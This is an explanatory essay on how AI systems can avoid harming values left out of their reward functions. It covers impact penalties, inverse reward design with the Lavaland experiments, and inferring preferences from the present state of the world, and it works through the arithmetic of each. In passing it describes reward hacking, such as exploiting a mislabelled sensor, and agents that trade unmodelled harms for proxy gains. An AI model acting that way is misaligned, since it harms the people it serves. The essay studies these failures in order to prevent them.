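# Preserving the status quo as a hedge against values a machine cannot represent

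## What gets left out of a machine's values, and why might leaving the world alone protect it?

Suppose someone tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. If the shortest path runs through the vase, the robot breaks it. The robot planned correctly, but its instructions gave the vase no weight. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* to introduce a general problem, which is that any list of values a machine takes from people is likely to omit some things that matter. Several lines of research in AI safety respond by steering the machine away from large or unfamiliar changes, in the hope that what the list omits will survive if the world stays roughly as it is.

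### States, features and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. At each step the world is in some state, which is a full description of the situation (the robot is by the sofa and the vase is intact). The robot, or more generally the agent, takes an action, and the state changes, sometimes partly by chance. Many models include a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state or course of action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

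A reward function seldom takes in the whole state. It works on features, which are measurable properties such as the number of steps taken or the number of broken vases. In the simplest and most common form, the reward is linear in the features:

r = w·φ

Here φ is the list of feature values and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight.

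In an invented example, the designer gives the robot a weight of 10 for reaching the door, −1 for each step and 0 for each broken vase. The straight path takes five steps and breaks the vase, earning 10 − 5 = 5. The detour takes seven steps and earns 10 − 7 = 3, so the robot takes the straight path. Any weight below −2 on broken vases would have made it take the detour.

The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote down, and the true reward is the function that would capture what the designer wants. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives figures for the gap between them in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box straight down into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, earns 45 on the proxy reward and 35 on the true reward. Taking a longer route that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that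 plans using the proxy reward therefore gives up eight points of true reward to gain two proxy points that have no value to the designer.

A designer can penalise a robot for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes "avoiding negative side effects" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so that the agent will wreck the rest for even a tiny advantage on its task.

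*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else. Omissions tend to fall in the second part, because a designer who builds a machine for a task has the task in mind. The second part has to cover whatever could happen outside the task, which is a much longer list, mostly of things that should stay as they are. Early AI research met a related difficulty, called the frame problem, in which anyone who describes what an action changes must also somehow describe everything it leaves unchanged.

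Researchers first studied this problem in grid worlds and have since turned to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for the problem in these newer agents during evaluation, for instance by giving an agent emulated tools so that risky actions show up without real consequences.

### Three degrees of omission

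An omitted feature is something that matters morally but is missing from the reward the designer gave the machine, or from the features the machine can use. It can be missing to different degrees, and the degree largely determines what a learning method can do about the omission.

An *unweighted* feature is one that the machine can measure but the proxy reward ignores. The vase in the room that Shah and colleagues built is an example, because the robot's features include a count of broken vases. The only error is the weight on that count, and any evidence about the right weight, such as a correction from the owner, could fix it.

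A *latent* feature is one that nobody named but that still affects the raw observations. For example, a robot with a camera but no vase detector receives different pixels from a vase than from bare floor. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar case with lava, for which the robot had no indicator, only unusual sensor readings. But the paper warns that if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward function would represent the true reward well, even though those values would contain the necessary information.

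A *traceless* feature makes no difference to anything the machine observes. For example, one of two identical vases on a shelf might be the last present the owner received from their mother. If the owner never mentions this and handles both vases alike, the robot can't learn which one to save, however much sensor data it collects.

These degrees describe how a machine relates to a consideration, and engineers can change that relation. Adding a detector turns a latent feature into an unweighted one. Preprocessing can do the reverse. For example, software that sorts every camera image into "floor", "wall" and "furniture" before the learner receives it may remove all information about the vase.

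### Why uncertainty does not fill the gap

A natural response is to make the machine unsure of its values. Such a learner holds a set of candidate reward functions, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The revised probabilities form the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate w is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if w were correct:

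P(w | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w) × P(w)

If a learner considers only reward functions that weight the same twenty features, then a reward that depends on a twenty-first has a prior probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because updating multiplies the prior. The learner can be very unsure whether broken vases are worse than muddy carpets and still be certain, in effect, that nothing outside its twenty features matters. Risk-averse planning, which means choosing the plan that does best under the least favourable reward functions still thought plausible, does not directly help, because every candidate ignores the missing feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which they do not expect to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it.

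This engineering fault is also a moral one. A person torn between two moral theories gives some credence to both and may hedge between them. But she gives none to a third theory she has never come across, however open-minded she feels, so her doubts will not lead her to act for its sake. She may one day hear an argument for it, whereas the learner's features stay the same until somebody changes them. Even recovering the true reward would not be enough, because it captures what the designer wants, which may be morally mistaken. For example, it may give no weight to excluded beings, meaning those whose interests matter but do not count in anything the learner represents or infers.

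A machine can sometimes detect that its features leave something out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from a person's correction when the correction makes little sense under any objective the robot considers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested this kind of reasoning with people and a robot arm, and found that it helped the robot recognise input it could not explain. The paper also describes what may be the biggest limitation, which is that a wrong set of hypotheses can explain the input fairly well, and the robot then treats the missing consideration as slight noise. Both proposals also depend on a person objecting, so the robot receives no puzzling correction when people don't notice a harm or don't mind it.

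### The bet and its assumptions

A machine that cannot represent a thing might still avoid damaging it by changing little. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) present this as an alternative to ever longer lists of prohibitions. They give the machine an ordinary goal and subtract an impact penalty, which grows with how much the machine changes the world. The penalty needs a baseline, which is the state or course of events to compare against. It also needs a deviation measure, which is a rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number.

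Suppose the real value of an action is w·φ + h, where w·φ is the part the learner can calculate from its features and h is the part that depends on what those features leave out. Compared with doing nothing, the action brings a known gain in w·φ and an unknown change in h. Doing nothing is the better choice if the expected loss in h is larger than the known gain. Three separate assumptions make this more likely.

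The **goodness assumption** is that the world is already in fairly good condition in the respects the learner cannot represent. Amodei and colleagues relied on it in 2016 when they wrote that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences", so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. In a family kitchen, for example, the knives may be out of a toddler's reach and a chair may stand where the grandmother likes the light. A visiting cleaner who puts everything back preserves both arrangements without knowing the reason for either. If the kitchen has a slow gas leak, the cleaner preserves that too. When conditions are bad enough, most changes are improvements, and the assumption may be badly wrong where present arrangements already harm beings left out of the machine's values.

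The **tracking assumption** is that changes the learner can measure go together with changes it cannot. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to satisfy it by measuring millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of quantities. They argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, "even without knowing anything about it". Work that builds on theirs, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), relies on the same idea.

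A landlord relies on tracking when he compares a flat with photographs taken before the tenancy. If the walls, floors and fittings look the same, the tenant probably did not flood the bathroom or run a workshop in the bedroom. But the photographs would not show that the tenant had read a diary from the desk drawer and put it back in the same place.

Lindner and colleagues describe an industrial version of the same failure. A chemical plant controller penalized for the mass of the plant's waste may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one whose waste is all harmless. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a more extreme example. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison.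 A useful measure of change must therefore already include some idea of which changes matter, and that idea has to come from the same fallible people whose original list was incomplete.

The **asymmetry assumption** is that a missed improvement does less harm, or is easier to remedy, than a loss. Turner and colleagues point out that designers can correct a faulty reward function after they see the agent misbehave, but by then the agent may have broken expensive equipment. Someone clearing out a dead relative's papers faces the same imbalance, because keeping a worthless box only takes up a shelf for another year, while throwing out the only photograph of a grandfather is permanent. The assumption doesn't hold for a doctor treating a stroke, because brain tissue lost through delay is as irrecoverable as any harm the treatment might do.

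Caution has a drawback even when the asymmetry holds. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a 2026 paper, studied agents built on language models, whose favours for one team could harm another, absent team. A penalty on the harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours that the researchers had set up as traps, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers knew which harm to penalise. A penalty meant to catch harms that nobody has named must apply far more broadly, and would presumably suppress more help.

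Asymmetry can partly make up for doubts about goodness, because the risk of permanent damage favours holding back even if improvement and damage are equally likely. It is much harder to see what could make up for a failure of tracking. Unless the machine does nothing at all, tracking is the only link between the changes it limits and the things it cannot represent.

### Three meanings of "status quo"

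"Leaving the world alone" is also ambiguous. Suppose someone switches on a robot in a house where a fire has just started in the kitchen. A robot that keeps to the kind of conditions its designer had in mind stays out of the burning room. A robot that preserves the present state tries to stop the fire from spreading. A robot that preserves the course events would take without it stands by while the house burns down.

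Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) relies on familiar conditions, because the robot uses the proxy reward only as far as the designer's own test situations support it. Shah and colleagues' method relies on the present state of the world, inferring preferences from it on the grounds that people have already been arranging it to suit themselves. Most side-effect penalties, including the one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), rely on what would happen without the agent.

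Amodei and colleagues had already seen why designers would stop measuring penalties against the starting state. An agent penalized for every difference from that state has a reason to resist all change, including natural processes and other people's actions. The alternative is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They saw that this is also difficult, because someone has to define doing nothing, and a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive.

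## How does inverse reward design make a machine wary of what its designer forgot?

The designer of a robot's reward function usually has particular places in mind and adjusts the function until the robot behaves well in them. Inverse reward design (IRD) therefore treats the function she wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence about what she wants, but only for the kinds of places where she tested the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot, Rob, has to drive to a target across dirt paths and grass lawns. Alice rewards quick arrival and penalises driving on grass, but she never thinks of lava. If Rob later meets some, her function gives it an arbitrary value, and Rob may drive into it if he maximises the function as written.

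Rob can avoid this by considering that Alice wrote the function for a training ground with no lava. A function that severely punished lava, or one that rewarded it, would have produced the same driving there. Her choice of function is therefore no evidence of whether she wants Rob to avoid lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning from what else the speaker could have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. IRD infers the intended reward function from one that someone has written down, much as an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from someone's actions.

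### From a written reward to a set of probabilities

The method needs a model of how designers choose. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better it makes Rob behave, by her own standards, in the training world:

P(proxy | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward)

The expected true reward is what Alice would really get, on average, if Rob planned with that proxy on the training ground. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick one of the best.

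For example, suppose the training ground has two routes to the target, a dirt path of six steps and a shortcut of four steps, three of them over grass. Each step lowers the reward by 1. Rob starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice doesn't mind grass or that each grass cell lowers her reward by a further 2. To simplify the arithmetic, assume she could have written only two proxies, one that leads Rob to take the path and one that leads it over the grass. She wrote the first.

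If Alice minds grass, the path is worth −6 to her and the shortcut −4 − 6 = −10. With β = 1, the chance that she would write the path proxy is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 98%. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −4, and the chance that she would write the path proxy is only 12%. Bayes' rule then gives 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), so Rob should be about 89% confident that she minds grass. With β = 2, his confidence should be 98%, because a more competent designer is less likely to have sent him the long way by mistake.

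Now let Rob also wonder about lava, whose weight might be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. Neither route crosses any lava. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in every term of the calculation, above and below the line, and it drops out. All three values explain Alice's proxy equally well, so each keeps its probability of one third. The posterior for the lava weight equals the prior, while the posterior for the grass weight has moved a long way. (This assumes that the prior treats the two weights as independent. If Rob started out thinking that people who mind grass tend to mind lava too, the evidence about grass would shift the lava weight as well.)

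The same thing happens if every training route has the same nonzero amount of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of a feature to every route leaves the posterior unchanged. If a motorway is equally loud wherever Rob drives on the training ground, Rob learns nothing about whether Alice likes the noise.

### The costly denominator

The denominators in that example had two terms because Alice had two proxies to choose from. A real designer could write any of an enormous number. For a candidate true reward with weights w, the posterior is

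P(w | proxy, training world) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature counts, such as six steps and no grass, that Rob would accumulate on the training ground by planning with Alice's proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy she might have written, each with its own φ̃. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find what Rob would do with that proxy, and there may be infinitely many terms.

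Without Z(w), a candidate that gave Alice a large reward whatever Rob did would score well as an explanation of any proxy, which would ruin the inference. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage by comparing the proxy she wrote with the others she could have written.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations, one of which draws a limited sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate under examination in that sum helped.

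The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the routes that Rob could take, which turns the calculation into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Rob plans on the training ground with Alice's proxy and records the feature counts. It then proceeds as if it had watched Alice demonstrate the task β times with those same counts, where β is larger the more competent Rob assumes she is. Rob therefore treats Alice's reward function as a description of good driving on that training ground only.

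### Why being unsure is not enough

Suppose Rob reaches a new map, where the route through a single lava cell takes four steps and the route around it takes eight. Each step still subtracts 1 from the reward, and the three lava weights are still equally likely.

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

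If Rob chooses the route with the best average reward, it drives through the lava. Its uncertainty makes no difference, because −10, 0 and +10 average to 0, the same value Rob would use if it were certain that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in general, planning for the expected reward under a range of candidate rewards gives the same plan as using their mean, so it discards the uncertainty obtained by inference.

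They therefore use risk-averse planning, and Rob takes the route around the lava, because its worst case is −8 against −14.

But Rob would also take the detour if the strange cell held a pot of gold. Alice's training ground had no gold either, so Rob has the same posterior over gold's reward as over lava's and makes the same plan. The detour saves 6 points if the cell is worth −10 but gives up 14 if it is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and use gold as their example.

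The protection therefore comes from the planning rule. Worst-case planning is a strict version of the asymmetry assumption, since it gives possible losses full weight and possible gains none. An engineer could instead put the pessimism into the prior. A robot that plans with the average of its possible reward weights would also take the detour if the average for lava were below −4. Either way, somebody has to decide beforehand that unfamiliar things should be treated with suspicion, because nothing in Alice's proxy implies it.

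Somebody also has to decide how suspicious the robot should be. If the possible lava weights ran only from −3 to +3, the worst case for crossing would be −7, and even the cautious robot would cross. If they had no lower limit, no prize could justify touching anything new. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that doesn't know the true reward and assumes that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. A designer who has forgotten about lava still has to set such a limit for terrain she hasn't thought of.

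### Worst compared with what?

Under worst-case planning, Rob's choice also depends on the zero point of the scores in the table, and this affects how the method treats the status quo. In the next table, the routes and lava weights are the same, but each route is scored relative to the other.

| Lava weight | Crossing, if the detour counts as zero | Detour, if the crossing counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
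| −10 | −6 | +6 |
| 0 | +4 | −4 |
| +10 | +14 | −14 |
| Worst case | −6 | −14 |

If the detour counts as zero, crossing might turn out 6 points worse, so Rob takes the detour. If crossing counts as zero, the detour might turn out 14 points worse, so Rob drives through the lava. The terrain and the candidate rewards are the same in both cases. A robot that plans using the average reward doesn't have this problem, because crossing is 4 points better on average wherever zero is set.

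An engineer can move the reward's zero point without noticing, because it depends on how she encodes the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the encoding happens to give one of two actions a zero for every feature, Rob will choose that action unless the other is better under every candidate reward. They conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they tried three. The reference point in effect determines what a cautious robot falls back on when it is unsure.

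The simplest choice is the initial state. The engineer sets all the features of Rob's starting position to zero, so staying there is worth zero under every candidate reward. Suppose a landslide has blocked the detour, and a target worth 10 lies four steps away across the strange cell. The trip is worth −4, 6 or 16, depending on the lava weight. Its average is 6, but Rob stays put because its worst case is below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this a desirable property when the posterior provides little information about what to do. It suits a robot on a lawn better than one in the middle of a road, where staying still may be the most dangerous option.

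Another option is to use the average feature counts from the training ground. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce the kind of trip Alice approved of, with about as many steps and as much grass. In the lava example it takes the detour, because the training trips contained no lava, so subtracting their average counts shifts every score by the same amount.

The remaining option compares each route with everything else that Rob could do on the new map. For each candidate reward, the planner subtracts the logarithm of a sum over all the available routes:

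c = log Σ exp(w·φ(route))

When one route is much better than the rest, c is close to that route's score, so the difference roughly measures how far a route falls short of the best one. If the lava example has only two routes, crossing falls short by about 6 when the cell is lava, and the detour falls short by about 14 when it is gold. The detour now has the worse worst case, so Rob crosses. The bias towards caution is gone because this reference point makes missed gold count as a loss.

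Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three before their main experiment, and the training feature counts did best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, where Rob could usually find a route much like the ones it already knew, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot moved from a lawn to a hospital may find no such route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, still presents comparison with baseline features as one of several options.

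Rob can't check infinitely many candidate rewards, so it plans for the worst case among a sample drawn from the posterior. It can score a whole route by the sampled candidate that gives the lowest total, or score each step by the candidate that values that step lowest. Scoring step by step is more pessimistic. Suppose a route crosses two strange cells, and one candidate values them at −10 and +10 while another values them at +10 and −10. Both candidates value the whole crossing at 0, but the step-by-step rule scores it at −20.

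The harsher rule nevertheless proved much more robust, and it made a bigger difference than anything else in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the sampling is responsible. Suppose there are five strange terrains, each with a weight of −10, 0 or +10, and Rob draws 20 candidates. For each terrain, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly have a weight of −10. But there is only about an 8% chance that at least one candidate has −10 for all five, which a whole-route rule needs to account for the full danger. If they are right, some of the method's caution compensates for a crude approximation.

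### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot crosses dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning with a robot that took the proxy literally, and recorded the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava.

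In two of the four versions, the robot received ready-made terrain labels. In one of these, described above, it had an indicator for lava, but the training maps contained no information about the indicator's weight.

The other labelled version tested reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on its stated reward by exploiting a flaw in it. Two sensors indicated whether a cell was dirt, grass or target. They always agreed in training, so Alice's proxy could rely on either one and produce the same behaviour. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as target and the second read it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally would head for the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor. An IRD robot gives equal credence to rewards that rely on the second sensor, so its worst-case planning prefers a target on which both sensors agree. This version had no feature for lava, and the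 robot avoided it because the two sensors disagreed.

IRD reduced lava entries in both labelled versions. The paper shows the rates as bars in a chart and doesn't list exact figures.

The two remaining versions were harder because the robot received no labels. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the researchers took 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on its output.

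An invented example with two sensor readings instead of 50 shows how a robot can be wary of something it has no name for. Suppose the sensors report brightness and heat, and that dirt, grass and targets differ in brightness but are all cold. The training maps then show how much Alice cares about brightness, but the weight on heat could be almost anything. Lava is as bright as dirt but very hot, so the candidate rewards disagree about it, and a risk-averse robot keeps away. If the robot had only the brightness sensor, lava and dirt would look the same, the candidates would agree about both, and the robot would drive into the lava.

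With raw observations, the results were much like those in the labelled versions, and the IRD robot avoided lava. With the classifier, all the methods did considerably worse. The classifier could only label cells as dirt, grass or target, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as a target, and such cells attracted the literal robot. The IRD robot had to explain behaviour that depended on the classifier's categories using a linear reward on the raw numbers, while also working out where that explanation was unreliable. This is discouraging for practical use, because engineers often put a classifier between a machine's sensors and its goals.

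The test was also easy in some respects. Lava covered a twentieth of the map, so a cautious robot could usually go around it. The researchers counted only entries into lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The designers were simulated, and in the labelled versions the researchers picked the proxies at random, so the results don't show whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes that the likelihood assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned studies with people to find out.

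### Where the wariness runs out

The experiments used linear rewards, which can't express some preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about red, green and blue colour values, for example. They draw the target in yellow, grass in green and lava in red, and a screen makes yellow by adding red to green. Any weights on red and green that make both lava and grass bad will therefore make the yellow target worse than either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which lets the robot question the designer, requires only a prior over true rewards and a practical way to approximate the posterior, so the rewards need not be linear. Allowing nonlinear rewards would solve the colour problem, but it would not help with a traceless feature.

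*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection to inverse reinforcement learning and related methods. It argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one at all. IRD's posterior covers only reward functions, so it can't express the second kind of doubt. The paper also argues that a reward inferred from behaviour in existing environments may stop applying once the machine has changed them. IRD partly addresses this by keeping its uncertainty about whatever the training world lacked. But when a machine greatly changes its surroundings, nearly everything becomes unfamiliar, and a rule that avoids the unfamiliar offers little guidance.

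The model of the designer is another weak point. It treats Alice's mistakes as random and assumes she is less likely to choose a proxy the worse its results for her on the training ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that real designers may err in systematic ways. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses "specification uncertainty" for a similar gap. It assumes that a designer could spell out her preferences given enough time, and that with almost no time she is unsure which specification represents them. This fits Alice, who would presumably have added lava given another week, but not a designer who gives no thought to the animals living under the lawn and would leave them out even if she had a year.

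*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps IRD's caution but measures uncertainty differently. The method trains several neural networks to estimate the long-run value of each action and measures how much they disagree. It also collects several human ratings of the same action and measures how much those vary. The agent has less confidence in actions where either kind of disagreement is high. This avoids IRD's computationally intensive inference, but it depends on an explicit assumption that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. If all the raters overlook the same thing, their ratings may agree closely, and so may the networks trained on those ratings.

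A more basic problem, which Krakovna and colleagues raise, is that IRD assumes the proxy is correct for the training environment. It can therefore prevent side effects in new situations, but not those the designer overlooked in training. Judging by the arithmetic, the method may even make such an oversight worse. Suppose the training room has a vase on the direct route, which takes five steps, and the way around takes seven. Alice forgets about the vase, and her proxy sends Rob straight through it. Rob starts with two equally likely candidates, one with no penalty for breaking the vase and one with a penalty of 10. As before, Alice could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and β is 1.

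If the vase carries no penalty, the direct route is worth −5 and the detour −7, so Alice would write the proxy she did with a probability of 88%. If the penalty is 10, the direct route is worth −15, and the probability falls to about 0.03%. Rob's credence that the vase matters therefore drops from one half to about one in 2,600. Because Rob saw a vase in training, it becomes almost certain that Alice doesn't care about it, whereas a robot that had never seen one would have stayed uncertain and avoided it.

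Assuming a less competent designer reduces the error but weakens everything else Rob learns. At β = 0.1, Rob keeps a 36% credence that the vase matters, but its confidence that Alice minds grass falls from 89% to 57%. The method has only one setting for trust in the designer, which applies equally to what she thought about and what she forgot. Rob treats any other harm that was already part of the training world, and that her proxy ignored, the same way as the vase. The vase was intact when Rob arrived, which is some evidence that the people who used the room had taken care not to break it, but IRD doesn't use that evidence.

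## What does the present state of the world reveal about what people want?

Shah and colleagues built a method on evidence that inverse reward design leaves unused, and the training room from the last example shows how much that evidence can matter. Suppose Alice crossed the room once before the robot arrived, and that she chose between the five-step route through the vase and the seven-step detour the way IRD assumes she chooses rewards, with β = 1. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the detour with a probability of 12%. If breaking it would cost her 10 points, that probability is 99.97%. The robot finds the vase intact, so she took the detour. If the robot started at even odds, its credence that the vase matters rises to 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.12), or about 89%. Her written reward had lowered that credence to one in 2,600. If she had crossed the room three times, it would rise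 to 99.8%, because someone who didn't care about the vase would have had to pick the longer route every time.

The inference works because Alice could easily have broken the vase and couldn't have put it back together. A robot can learn only about preferences that would have left visible evidence. The same room may reveal nothing about whether Alice likes walking on carpet, since it looks the same whether or not she has walked on it. But *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a carpet that is informative because it lies across a shortcut and is still pristine, so people must have been going around it.

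### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice acted for T steps, starting in some state s₋T and ending in the state s₀ that the robot observes. She acts almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better. If θ is the list of weights in her reward function, the probability of a whole history of states and actions is

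p(history | θ) = p(s₋T) × the product over all steps of [π(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action)]

Here π is Alice's policy and P describes how the world responds to her. The robot didn't see any of this history except its last state, so it adds up every history that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories ending in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, with a prior that favours weights near zero.

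The algorithm starts with a guess about Alice's preferences, such as that she likes breaking vases, and improves it. A person with that preference would probably have broken the vase, but every history that ends in the observed room contains an unbroken one, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases. For each feature, it compares these histories, weighted by their probability under the current guess, with what a person with the guessed preferences would be expected to do. It stops when the two match. In a small grid world, a computer can do this exactly by working through the time steps one at a time instead of listing every history.

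All this requires the robot to know how the world works. If it didn't know that hard water leaves limescale, it would have to explain the limescale in a kettle as something Alice had put there on purpose.

### Adding the inferred preferences to a task

The inferred reward is a poor guide to action by itself. The robot inferred it by assuming that Alice was steering towards s₀, so the reward will probably rank s₀ above every other state, in which case the best plan is to do nothing. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". It is a nuisance in a household robot because, as *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) observes, chores are changes that people want made to the current state of their house.

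Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to the proxy reward that Alice wrote down:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

λ sets how much weight the proxy, the written instruction, receives. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points for reaching the door by the shortcut and 8 by the detour. The inferred reward subtracts 3 points for breaking the vase on the shortcut and 1 for ending up away from the starting position. The shortcut is then worth 10λ − 4, the detour 8λ − 1 and staying put 0. The robot stays put if λ is below 0.125, takes the detour if λ is between 0.125 and 1.5, and breaks the vase if λ is above 1.5.

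The experiments don't show how a designer would find a value in between. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared. The team that later extended RLSP saw no clear way to set λ, because the right value depends on the scale of each reward. They knew that their proxies led to bad behaviour, so they increased the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. A designer who has forgotten about the vase can't do this, because they don't know that the behaviour needs to change.

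### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five grid worlds and compared RLSP with three other policies. One follows the proxy alone. Another adds a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of s₀. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table covers the case where the robot knows where Alice started.

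| World | Proxy alone | Penalty on feature changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
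| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second world, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is one of the features, so the penalty on feature changes leads the robot to break the train immediately to keep it in the same place. RLSP learns that Alice avoids breaking trains, but it gives the train's position no weight because no preference about it would help explain the observed state.

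The apple world has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and contains two apples when the robot arrives. The proxy reward is always zero, so it gives the robot no instructions. A robot using RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and continues harvesting, while a robot using either penalty leaves the apples on the trees.

In the battery world, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds the train working and one battery left. The proxy rewards a working train in the easy version, but only the purple door in the hard version. With either penalty, the robot lets the train stop in the hard version because using up the last battery counts as damage. RLSP infers that Alice was willing to use up a battery to keep the train running, so the robot does the same.

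The apple and battery examples show that the method, unlike a blanket penalty, can allow irreversible side effects that people want and infer a task that nobody mentioned. Shah and colleagues are not sure that inferring tasks is desirable, since a robot might carry out the inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

The inferred weights were also less accurate than the behaviour they produced. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would explain why a battery was missing. The mistake was harmless there because batteries were only used to power the train. In a house with a torch and a smoke alarm, a robot that assigned batteries a negative value might get rid of the spares.

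The researchers designed these worlds to display RLSP's properties, and in each of them a simulated Alice really had been acting on her preferences. The successes therefore show that a single state can contain enough information in principle, but not how often real rooms do.

### What the robot assumes about Alice's past

RLSP fails in the last world because the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so s₀ is about equally likely either way. But the vase is on the robot's route to the purple door, and the robot walks over it.

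The robot is right that Alice's behaviour provides no evidence, but it then handles that lack of evidence badly. RLSP settles on a single best list of weights, and the prior pulls any weight without evidence towards zero, so the robot acts as if Alice doesn't care when it doesn't know whether she does. An IRD robot that met its first vase after training would have kept its uncertainty and planned for the worst case. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version of RLSP that estimates the whole posterior, and they suggest using it for risk-averse planning. In their first trials it was slower and noisier, and they reduced the posterior to its average, which discards the uncertainty again.

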